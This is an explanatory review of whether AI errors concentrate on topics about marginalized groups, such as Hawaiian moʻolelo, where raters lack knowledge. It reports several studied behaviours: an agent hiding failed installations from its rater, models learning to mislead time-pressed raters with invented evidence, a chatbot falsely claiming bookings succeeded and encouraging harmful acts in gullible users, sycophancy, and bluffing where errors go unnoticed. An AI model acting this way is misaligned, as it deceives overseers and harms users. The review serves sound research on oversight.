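# Do AI Errors Concentrate Where Users and Raters Lack Knowledge? Evidence on Topics About Marginalized Groups

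## The claim and how it could be tested

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini write text or make images on request. Companies build them from very large collections of existing text, then adjust them using judgements of their answers by paid workers, ordinary users and, increasingly, other AI models. Critics suspect that this process works worst on topics about marginalized groups, meaning groups with little power over, or presence in, the institutions that produce and check public knowledge. If few of the people judging answers know much about these topics, errors might be more common there, or might just go unnoticed more often.

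*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of such an error from workshops with 22 public-school educators on Oʻahu. One teacher had used ChatGPT to organize the year's moʻolelo, the Hawaiian cultural stories that are a core part of state standards. The class had read a story about Māui and the finding of the Hawaiian islands, but ChatGPT's text was about Māui getting the sun, a different moʻolelo. The teacher caught the mix-up, but someone new to the stories probably wouldn't have, since both feature Māui and the text would read well.

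Other failures contain no false statement, so a fact-checker going sentence by sentence would miss them. Zhao and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT answer about Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi. It says that the islanders welcomed Cook at first, that tensions grew, and that the visit "ended tragically" with his death in 1779. The answer leaves out Cook's attempt to kidnap the ruling chief Kalaniʻōpuʻu and the diseases that Cook's crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians.

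### Who judges the answers

A large language model (LLM) first learns to predict which words come next in a huge body of text, picking up facts, styles and prejudices along the way. No one judges its answers at this stage. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the next stage, training on human feedback, into four steps. Raters, the people a company pays or asks to judge answers, rank several possible answers to the same request. The company combines the rankings where more than one rater saw the same answers. It uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how raters would score any answer. Finally, it adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and learn from the rankings directly. Others replace the human rater with an LLM judge, a language model that rates answers at a much lower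 cost.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that ChatGPT updates went through before release at the time: fixed sets of test questions, hands-on sessions with in-house experts, safety tests, and a trial in which the company counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from a small number of users. After release, users judge the product. OpenAI wrote the post because these checks had failed to stop an April 2025 update that caused the model to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Some of the expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the test scores and the trial users' feedback were positive, so OpenAI launched the update. It began withdrawing the update within days, and suspected that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had contributed to the problem.

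Anyone who looks for flattery can see it, but when an AI mixes up a moʻolelo (a traditional Hawaiian story), only a user who knows the story can give an informed thumbs-down.

So it matters how companies choose raters, and the published criteria have had little to do with knowledge of particular subjects. Coyne recounts that for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, the company screened raters partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. It also tested whether candidates could flag sensitive speech, and asked them how well they could recognize it for different groups. That is closer to testing subject knowledge, though a rater can recognize insults to a group without knowing its history. Anthropic, in work from the same year, mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

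Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, following a TechCrunch story, reported in December 2024 that Google had told contract raters to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise. Instead, they were told to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms". If so, an error that these raters missed would make Google's measurement of Gemini less accurate without directly training Gemini to repeat it.

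### Five claims in one

People who say that AI errors concentrate where raters lack knowledge may mean any of five things:

- Errors are more frequent on topics about marginalized groups. The error rate, which is the share of answers that are wrong by a stated standard, is higher there.
- Raters and users catch fewer of the errors. The detection rate, the share of wrong answers that a given person recognizes as wrong, is lower.
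- The failure to catch errors produces more of them, because training rewards answers that raters wrongly approved.
- Each error does more harm.
- Oversight varies with who is watching, so the same system may get a real check in front of one audience and none in front of another.

Any of these claims can be true when the others are false, so each needs its own kind of evidence. A benchmark with trustworthy answers can show that the error rate is higher, but not why. To measure how well people detect errors, researchers have to show them known errors. The causal claim needs a training experiment, or at least an argument about what training rewards when raters can't see a mistake.

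Error rates also don't measure harm. Zhao and colleagues argue that a mistranslated moʻolelo can distort how later generations understand a tradition, because the stories carry moral lessons and transmit the culture. That is a plausible reason to weigh such errors heavily, but error rates can't confirm it.

Oversight cannot rely on ordinary users to notice every important problem. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes an experiment in which lay participants looked at training images for an emotion-recognition system and failed to notice that every happy face was white and every unhappy face was Black. The system classified faces rather than generating content, so the result applies to generative systems only by analogy.

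### Topic, user and language

Studies in this area often fail to separate the group a topic concerns, the person asking, and the language they use. If a tourist asks in English about moʻolelo (Hawaiian stories and histories), only the topic relates to Native Hawaiians. A Native Hawaiian pupil asking in Hawaiian about fractions changes the user and the language but keeps the topic neutral. If a system does badly when that pupil asks in Hawaiian about Hawaiian history, the result alone won't show whether the topic, the user or the language was responsible.

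Some designs partly separate them. *JuICE* (2026), which tests whether LLM judges notice cultural mistakes, uses answers about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. For the last three countries, it includes answers in both English and the main local language, so the topic can stay fixed while the language changes. In one example, a story set in Indonesia mentions jasmine as a pleasant city smell. An Indonesian reader would associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies whether the story was in Indonesian or English.

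Countries are also crude units of comparison. *TALES* (2025), a study of AI-written stories set in India, found misrepresentation throughout, but it was worse in Indian languages with less digital text and for people from lesser-known regions. An average for India would hide these differences, and a comparison of "Western" with "non-Western" topics would hide them even more.

The language problem also affects LLM judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges across several languages. Languages with little digital text made up at least half of those tested in only 8 of the papers.

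### Errors that nobody catches

An uncaught error is a wrong answer that its rater or user accepts. The number of them depends on the error rate and the detection rate together:

uncaught errors = answers × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers on a topic its raters know well and 1,000 on a topic they don't. These figures are invented.

| | Familiar topic | Unfamiliar topic, same error rate | Unfamiliar topic, higher error rate |
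|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Caught | 80 | 30 | 45 |
| Uncaught | 20 | 70 | 105 |

The unfamiliar topic has three and a half times as many uncaught errors, even though the system is wrong equally often on both topics. Uncaught errors can therefore be concentrated in one topic even when errors overall are not. At the familiar topic's detection rate of 80%, the system would have to be wrong 35% of the time to leave 70 errors uncaught.

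A company that counts only the errors that raters catch will see 80 on the familiar topic and 30 on the unfamiliar one, and may conclude that the unfamiliar topic needs less work. It could draw the same conclusion at the higher error rate, where raters catch 45. A low number of complaints could mean that the system is very good or that its audience can't recognize the mistakes.

The detection rate depends on both the topic and who is judging. The Oʻahu teacher and a newly hired contractor could look at the same thousand answers and have very different rates. The knowledge gap is the difference in detection rate between people who know a subject and the people who usually judge answers about it. A high detection rate doesn't prove knowledge by itself, because a rater who marked every answer wrong would score 100%. A fair test must also count the correct answers that people reject.

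### The rival explanation

A simpler reason to expect errors on these topics, unrelated to raters, is that models learn facts poorly when those facts are rare in their training data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the research on this scarcity. Each time a fact appears in training, it slightly changes the model's internal settings. A rare fact makes few such changes, and later training on common material can overwrite them. When asked about the rare fact, the model tends to give a generic answer that would usually be right, and it writes this as fluently as anything else. Larger models do better, but *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites earlier findings that they still recall rare facts less well than common ones.

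*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models answer when sources disagree about an obscure fact. Its 1,094 questions each have two verified answers and draw on web pages that standard quality filters remove from training data. The best of 32 models gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions and only one answer to nearly all the rest. The dominant account had more exposure in web text, and models were more likely to recall both accounts when the minority account's exposure was higher. Most of the questions are not about marginalized groups (the largest category is news and public information), but the pattern resembles the Cook answer and can be explained without raters. Part of the scarcity also comes from the pages that companies filter out.

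Data scarcity and uninformed raters tend to occur together, so they are easy to confuse. A community with little presence in publishing and universities leaves less text on the web, and fewer of its members or scholars are likely to become raters. Badhe and colleagues note that checking rare knowledge depends on finding experts who have it, and that users often turn to a model because they can't verify the answer themselves. For Indigenous topics, Zhao and colleagues cite both a shortage of data and auditors who lack the cultural knowledge to recognize a harm.

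To separate the effect of scarce training text from the effect of raters' lack of knowledge, researchers would need to vary both. They would pick topics with much or little training text, train copies of one model on ratings from people who do or don't know the subject, and measure each copy's error rate on both kinds of topic against answers that neither group of raters supplied.

| | Raters know the subject | Raters do not know the subject |
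|---|---|---|
| Much training text | Few errors on either explanation | More errors only if rater ignorance matters |
| Little training text | More errors only if data scarcity matters | More errors on either explanation |

Topics about marginalized groups mostly sit in the bottom right, where both explanations predict a high error rate. The mixed cases are more useful for telling the explanations apart. A doctor rating answers about law belongs in the top right, because legal text is plentiful but the doctor doesn't know law. Hawaiian-immersion teachers rating answers about moʻolelo belong in the bottom left, because they know the subject but there is little text about it. Both explanations could be partly right. Errors would then rise both when text is scarce and when raters lack knowledge, and where both are true, perhaps by more than the sum of the two separate increases.

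The same grid works for detection, except that everyone should see the same answers. Otherwise, differences in the errors they catch could come from differences in what the system wrote.

LLM judges are poor substitutes for uninformed raters. A judge is trained on much the same kind of text as the system it judges, so when little text exists on a topic, both are likely to lack knowledge of it. The comparison then can't separate the effect of scarce text from the effect of rater ignorance. *JuICE* similarly warns that better instructions cannot supply cultural knowledge a judge model lacks.

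### What counts as an error

Measuring an error rate requires a reference answer or expert judgement to score against. Without one, researchers measure only whether raters approved, and errors the raters missed go uncounted. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the usual method, in which an LLM judge is given the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and is asked whether the system's answer is correct. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference tend to accept wrong answers, while judges that rely only on references are limited by any gaps in them. Averaging several judges doesn't correct an error they share.

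Answer lists commonly omit valid answers. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test on the foundations of early reading, reports that some of its own lists did, which was noticed because many models kept giving the same unlisted synonym. On a subject that few models know, a correct but unlisted answer might come up only once, look like a mistake, and remain marked wrong.

Human reference judgements have the same weakness if they come from outsiders. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice, states that the crowd workers who validated its scores were not experts in the fields involved, such as finance and healthcare communication, and may have judged from a surface reading.

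For some questions, even careful work can't establish a single right answer. Pan and colleagues found reputable sources giving both 26 and 27 August 1910 as Mother Teresa's date of birth. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that three communication experts mostly agreed in their ratings of conversations but sometimes reasonably differed, and concluded that expert ratings should not serve as ground truth. In parts of gender medicine, the choice of reference answer is disputed.

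Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, distinguish people who know a subject through professional training from those who know it through lived experience. In their research on a cash-aid programme in Togo that used mobile-phone records, privacy specialists worried about surveillance and consent, while villagers worried about what a spouse or neighbour might learn. Kahn and Kohli do not think either group was wrong, and a reference answer from only one group would have missed the other's concerns.

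*JuICE* counts an error only when every native speaker who checked it agrees, so the errors it lists are fairly reliable, but it leaves out some real ones. Its annotators came largely from university circles, so it is most likely to miss errors that older or less educated speakers would have noticed.

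## What theory predicts when raters cannot see an error

Training on human feedback moves a model towards the answers its raters approve, so an error they miss gets the same reward as a correct answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the consequences mathematically. The raters in its analysis lack information rather than expertise, but much of the argument applies to both.

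### Training on what the rater believes

The main example is an AI agent that has to install graphics-card drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. The rater sees only a log. The agent can discard error messages by adding a few characters to its command, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. If the drivers appear in the log but CUDA doesn't, the agent may have stopped after installing the drivers, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the failure.

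The rater values stopping after the drivers at 1 point, a full installation at 11 and an openly reported failure at −4. A hidden failure is worth −4 minus a penalty for hiding it, or −9 if the penalty is 5. The rater can't tell a hidden failure from an early stop, because both leave the same silent log. If the rater thinks a hidden failure has probability p, the silent log scores 1 − 10p, which beats the −4 for an open failure whenever p is below one half. Training then teaches the agent to hide its failures, even though the rater thinks a hidden failure is worse than an open one. When Lang and colleagues simulated this example, the agent switched to hiding exactly where the formula predicts.

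The general version needs two scores for everything that happens. The true return, G, is the score the rater would give with full information. The observed return, G_obs, is the score the rater expects to be right after seeing only part of what happened. A policy is a model's way of behaving across all situations, and every policy has an average of each score:

J = average of G over everything the policy does

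J_obs = average of G_obs over everything the policy does

A company wants a high J, but its raters' choices carry information only about G_obs. With enough comparisons, training that takes those choices at face value maximizes J_obs.

Raters can be wrong in either direction. The overestimation error is G_obs − G when that is positive, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues use these to define two faults, each relative to some other policy:

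- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because the rater overrates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J. The rater underrates it less, but it does worse work.

Hiding the failed installation is deceptive inflation, which by definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends each weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor going through last week's work. The advisor learns more about what the student did, but they have no time left to plan what comes next.

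Their theorem compares a truly best policy that does not maximize J_obs with a policy that maximizes J_obs but not J. The second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because, for any policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals J_obs − J. This difference is larger for the second policy, which has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the first. The second policy must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error or both.

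Under the theorem, a limited view doesn't always spoil training. Lang and colleagues construct a case where the selected policy looks better than it is but is still the best available. In another, the selected policy is better than it looks, but a different one would have been better still.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training finds the policy with the highest J_obs. Real training has limited data and may stop well short of the highest J_obs. The theorem also covers newer methods that learn from rankings without a separate reward model.

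The rater in the model is a single person with fixed values who assigns a probability to everything that might have happened and usually prefers the option with the higher expected score. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic but optimistic, because they expect real raters to cause at least as many problems.

Training can sometimes correct for what raters can't see. In four small tests where ordinary training failed to find the best policy, a version that took account of the rater's beliefs found it in three, but it needed to know exactly what those beliefs were. Even then, if two outcomes always look the same to a rater, the ratings can reveal only an average of their values. Lang and colleagues also give an example with three outcomes, two of which look identical to the rater. No way of choosing between the outcomes would lead training to the best policy in that case, so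 telling the rater to be stricter or more generous wouldn't help.

### When the rater sees everything but lacks knowledge

A rater checking ChatGPT's text about Māui can see every word but may not be able to tell whether it is the right moʻolelo. In the theory's terms, "what happened" includes both the text and the facts it should match, and two texts that look equally good to the rater count as the same observation. Lang and colleagues mention evaluators who do "not fully understand" what they see, but don't develop the case. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates their result for evaluators who lack the time and capacity to assess everything an agent did, which is close to lacking knowledge.

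In the software example, the agent detects that the installation failed. On a poorly documented topic, the model may lack the correct information, as raters do. In that case, it cannot hide that information and can only vary how confident it sounds.

Raters may also be mistaken rather than unsure. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, warns that raters who can't fully understand an answer may mark it down when it is correct, or approve it when it is wrong but looks convincing. A rater who knows only the story of Māui and the sun might reject a correct account of Māui finding the islands. Training on such ratings would push a model towards the version outsiders already recognize.

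However, raters can sometimes look up what they don't know, whereas they can't recover a deleted error message. Looking something up only works if a reliable source exists and the rater has time to find it.

### When bluffing pays

Suppose a model is unsure about a question. A hedged answer, which admits the uncertainty, earns an approval of 0.6. A confident answer earns 0.9 if it is right or if the rater doesn't notice that it is wrong, and 0 if the rater catches the error. These numbers are invented. If confident answers are right half the time and d is the detection rate, their expected approval is:

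0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (1 − d) × 0.9 = 0.9 × (1 − 0.5d)

This is more than 0.6 whenever d is below two thirds.

| Detection rate | Confident answer | Hedged answer | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.45 | 0.60 | Hedging |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.60 | Hedging |
| 67% | 0.60 | 0.60 | Neither |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.60 | Bluffing |
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Bluffing |

If raters catch 80% of errors on a familiar topic and 30% on an unfamiliar one, a model equally unsure about both would learn to hedge on the first and answer confidently on the second. Its confident answers are a case of deceptive inflation, because raters who catch 30% of errors value them at 0.77 on average, when their true value is 0.45. These raters would value confident answers at 0.63 on average even if every one were wrong.

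When several people rate a topic, d is their average rate of catching errors. If specialists catch 90% of errors and everyone else catches 30%, specialists would have to do about 61% of the rating before hedging became the better strategy. A few specialists in a large pool would change d very little.

The raters in this example trust any answer in which they see no flaw. A rater who knew that half of the model's confident answers on the topic were wrong would trust them less. If that rater caught 30% of the errors, about 59% of the answers that passed the check would be right, so the rater would score each of those 0.53 instead of 0.9. Confident answers would then average 0.45, and the model would no longer gain by bluffing, even though the rater knew no more about the subject.

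Lang and colleagues prove more generally that J_obs equals J if a rater knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly. They consider these conditions unrealistic. A rater could learn how often the model is wrong on a topic only after someone who knows the topic had checked its answers.

### Facts that appear once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain how errors can arise without uninformed raters. They start with the base model, a language model before any feedback training. Some facts follow no pattern. For example, knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. A base model imitates text in which people state birthdays, so it will often give a date for someone whose birthday it has never seen, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

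"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Nobody can directly count the facts missing from a text, but the facts that appear once help estimate how much is missing. The method comes from Alan Turing, who found that the share of items in a sample that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. A topic with many facts that appear only once therefore probably has many more that never reached the training text.

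The full bound subtracts small corrections and a term for how far the model's probabilities differ from those of its training text. A model can therefore avoid the bound by saying "I don't know" more often than a faithful imitation of that text would. Errors like these are inevitable only in base models.

Country capitals appear often in training data, and models rarely get them wrong, while an obituary may appear only once. Much of what a small community records about itself probably appears about as rarely as an obituary, though the proof doesn't mention communities or groups. The proof also covers only arbitrary facts with a single right answer. A moʻolelo has a plot and recurring characters, and can have several versions, so the bound can't predict how often a model will get one wrong.

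Repetition does not always prevent errors, either. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of the work, notes that models often invent references to books and articles, even though authors tend to list their publications in many places. It suggests that a neural network stores such details less reliably than a database does.

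The theory is less useful for one-sided accounts. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the framework, from 2024, defines a fact as any statement that the source documents can contain, with no separate idea of truth. If most texts about Captain Cook leave out the kidnapping attempt, a model that does the same has made no error by this standard. The 2025 proof assumes that the training text has no errors, and Kalai and colleagues treat copied falsehoods as a separate problem.

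### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. When "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess can raise a model's score but not lower it. Developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and models, so the incentive to guess affects how models are built as well as how they are tested.

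Kalai and colleagues tested a simple fix on four leading models, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and withheld its answers if they were inconsistent. For OpenAI's GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% of the total. Correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject the fix.

These benchmarks have reference answers, so in principle they catch every error. Guessing still raises a model's expected score, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". If "I don't know" earned partial credit, guessing would help only when the model's chance of being right exceeded that fraction of full credit. In the bluffing example, a hedged answer earns two thirds as much as a correct one, so a model should answer confidently only when it is more than 67% likely to be right if raters catch every error, but always if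 they catch 30% of errors.

A model may learn to guess because the scoring gives too little credit for hedging, because raters miss its errors, or both. The two causes can overlap on a single benchmark. Kalai and colleagues note that several of the benchmarks they examined use LLM judges, which may sometimes accept a bluff as correct.

### How the predictions differ

A confident wrong date could result from scarce training text, scoring that rewards guessing, or raters who don't know the topic. These causes are easier to tell apart by looking at when the error appears and what removes it.

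| | Scarce training text | No credit for "I don't know" | Raters who miss errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical fault | Wrong names, dates and other details | Guesses in place of admitted uncertainty | Answers that look better to raters than they are |
| Before feedback training | Already present | Not yet a factor | Not yet a factor |
| As later training continues | Stays or shrinks | Grows wherever the model is unsure | Grows most where raters know least |
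| Give the model reliable documents | Removes many errors | Helps when the documents contain the answer | May not help if raters prefer a familiar error |
| Use raters who know the subject | Adds few facts, but can teach hedging | Little change unless the scoring changes | Removes much of the fault |

A document can supply a fact that the model lacks, and it can help a rater who also lacks that fact check the answer. Giving documents to both would improve the answers under either explanation, so that experiment couldn't distinguish between the explanations. Giving documents only to the model would be more informative. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which searching for documents reduced errors, but note that the scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

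If raters miss errors on topics they don't know, feedback training should reduce errors less on those topics than on familiar ones, or even increase them, including where there is plenty of training text. Kalai and colleagues report that such training has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but many raters can recognize those. An overall fall in errors therefore wouldn't rule out a problem with raters.

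Changes in a model's confidence are also hard to interpret. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards high-scoring answers), but matched less well afterwards. Raters who reward confidence could cause this, but so could test scoring. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research, Vempala blames training that penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Even good training could weaken the match, since Kalai and colleagues show that a model that makes no errors can't match its training text the way a base model does.

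### Whether honesty carries over

The bluffing example treats each topic separately, but companies train one model on all of them. If raters catch bluffs about cooking, law and football, the model might learn to hedge whenever it is unsure, including about Hawaiian history. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity contains signals of whether its answers are accurate, so the model may be able to learn this. Hedging based on those signals wouldn't depend on who rated which topic.

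Suppose a model must adopt the same habit on every topic, and its raters catch 80% of errors on familiar topics and 30% on unfamiliar ones. Hedging then earns more reward overall as long as unfamiliar topics make up less than about 27% of the training questions. Topics that few raters know may well be a small share, so the honesty the model learns on familiar topics would carry over to them.

But a model that can tell the topics apart gets more reward by hedging where raters would catch an error and bluffing where they wouldn't. Topics are usually easy to tell apart, so the protection depends on the model learning the simpler habit of treating them all alike before it learns the higher-reward one.

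Carry-over also looks incomplete on questions with known answers. When Kalai and colleagues told four models how heavily a test would penalize errors, the models abstained more as the penalty rose. But when the penalty for an error was three or nine times the reward for a correct answer, all four would have scored better by never answering.

Ratings alone can't determine which habit a model will learn. Lang and colleagues prove that several standards can fit the same ratings perfectly, and what the model learns then depends on the training method's built-in tendencies. Only experiments can reveal those tendencies, how often real raters miss errors, and how far ordinary training moves a model towards bluffing. Lang and colleagues cite early experiments in which feedback from raters with limited time or a partial view produced deceptive behaviour.

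## Training experiments with raters who cannot check the answers

Lang and colleagues' theorem predicts that when raters can't see errors, training can make a model look better than it is. In 2024, two research groups tested related ideas by training language models that were small by today's standards. Google and Anthropic published newer experiments in 2026. Some of this work involved raters who were short of time, easy to persuade or unable to see part of what the model did, and some tested whether good behaviour carries over from one situation to another. None of it used topics about marginalized groups, so it applies to a subject like Hawaiian history only by analogy.

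### Three minutes to check an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied ordinary training on human feedback (RLHF), using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

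The raters were capable. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Ten computing or electronic engineering students, all experienced Python programmers, judged the programs. The researchers had dropped candidates who did badly or carelessly in a practice round, and they paid more for correct judgements. But the readers had only three minutes per question, and the average passage would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

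Both models had about 7 billion parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. The reading model was based on Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023. Wen and colleagues trained it in two runs, each with its own reward model. The first reward model had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in the same reading task. The second had learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose the better of two models' answers. Those users are often untrained and may spend only a minute on a comparison.

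For programming, Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' judgements, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one rater's judgements and another's. The correlation between a program's correctness and the raters' judgements was lower, at 0.49.

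Human raters then judged each model's answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which version produced them. Training raised approval in all three runs but barely improved correctness.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
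| Wrong answers accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgements of any kind, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken judgements of any kind, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The figures for wrong answers accepted cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The number of errors was therefore the same for both, but the number that raters missed rose by 50% to 62%. The last two rows also count correct answers that raters rejected. Raters did worse than chance when judging answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward.

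The raters put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Depending on the run, between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes after training, so a few gullible people don't account for the result. The programming result is the least certain statistically because it came from only ten raters.

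The detection rate fell during training in these experiments, from 59% to 35% in the first reading run and from 70% to 52% in programming, whereas the invented bluffing example kept it fixed. A company that tests its raters on an early version of a model could therefore overestimate how many errors they will catch in the finished one.

### How wrong answers became convincing

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. It might begin by defending answer A and end by defending answer B, or quote evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their fallacies harder to spot. It invented evidence both before and after training, but more convincingly after. On a question about academic publishing, it made up economic statistics, and a rater wrote that they showed the answer was correct.

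After training, the programming model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas earlier ones had typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version. The programs had also become harder to read, so raters relied even more on their own tests.

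A rater who doesn't know a subject can still judge an answer by whether it is consistent and cites evidence. Training improved the reading model's wrong answers on both counts, and an outsider reading a moʻolelo would have little else to judge by.

Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check a model's answers can be misled in the same way as raters, so they may not notice the change either. They also tried a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a wrong answer. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. The signals of accuracy that Kalai and colleagues describe may still exist, but this method didn't find them.

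### A reward that tracks correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward based only on correctness. The reading model earned it by choosing the correct answer, and the programming model by passing all the benchmark's tests. Raters then judged the answers to 160 of the original 250 questions.

This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. Raters were also much less likely to accept wrong answers than after ordinary training. The ordinary reward had therefore left in place errors that a better one would have removed. This supports only a modest form of the claim that missed errors lead to more errors, because ordinary training did not make the models noticeably less accurate.

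A company that chose between the models by rater approval could also have picked the less accurate one. The correctness reward ignored the reading model's explanations, which stayed unconvincing, so raters often said they weren't sure. In programming, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness more closely.

There are three reasons to be careful about applying this to topics that raters don't know:

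- The raters lacked time rather than knowledge. The passage was in front of them, so another half hour would probably have helped. It might not on a poorly documented subject.
- The models were able to learn the tasks. If a model has seen almost no text on a subject, even perfect ratings can't supply much of what it is missing.
- The reading model had to pick an answer. It couldn't say that it didn't know, so the experiment didn't test whether raters who miss errors teach a model to bluff instead of hedging.

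Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability, but they suggest that future research do so. Their results therefore can't show how much of the harm would disappear if the raters knew more.

### Users who are easy to influence

Raters at least try to judge whether an answer is right, while users may click thumbs-up for other reasons. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model on the reactions of users simulated by other language models. The model behaved well at first in almost all the test situations.

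In one situation, a simulated user asks a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot told them about the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to ask for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or to talk the user out of the trip. The software agent in Lang and colleagues' theory similarly hides a failed installation from its rater.

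In another situation, simulated users had therapy-like conversations with the chatbot and described temptations such as drug use, violence or theft. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them and even advised them on how to carry out their plans. Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user would react this way, so they divided the users into two groups. The background text implied that some users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent and could make their own decisions.

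The chatbot learned to distinguish easily influenced users from the rest. Even when they made up only 2% of users, it encouraged harmful behaviour in them and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

This result is evidence against the idea that honesty will carry over from familiar topics to unfamiliar ones. The model was rewarded for good behaviour with 98% of users, yet it still learned to behave badly with the other 2%. It could distinguish them because the background text contained a clue about which users would reward harmful advice, and a question's topic could serve as a similar clue.

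The comparison is limited because being easily influenced is different from belonging to a marginalized group or lacking knowledge of a subject. The harm in the therapy conversations also came from bad advice rather than factual errors, and real users may behave differently from simulated ones. Still, OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model too flattering, suggests that feedback from real users can cause problems too.

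Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. They also had an LLM judge remove problematic conversations before the model learned from them. This worked somewhat better, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than they had before training.

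Manipulation is at least a general fault that a judge might spot on any topic, unlike a mix-up between two Māui stories.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people something else to check. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalized a model for shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended) it discussed in this reasoning.

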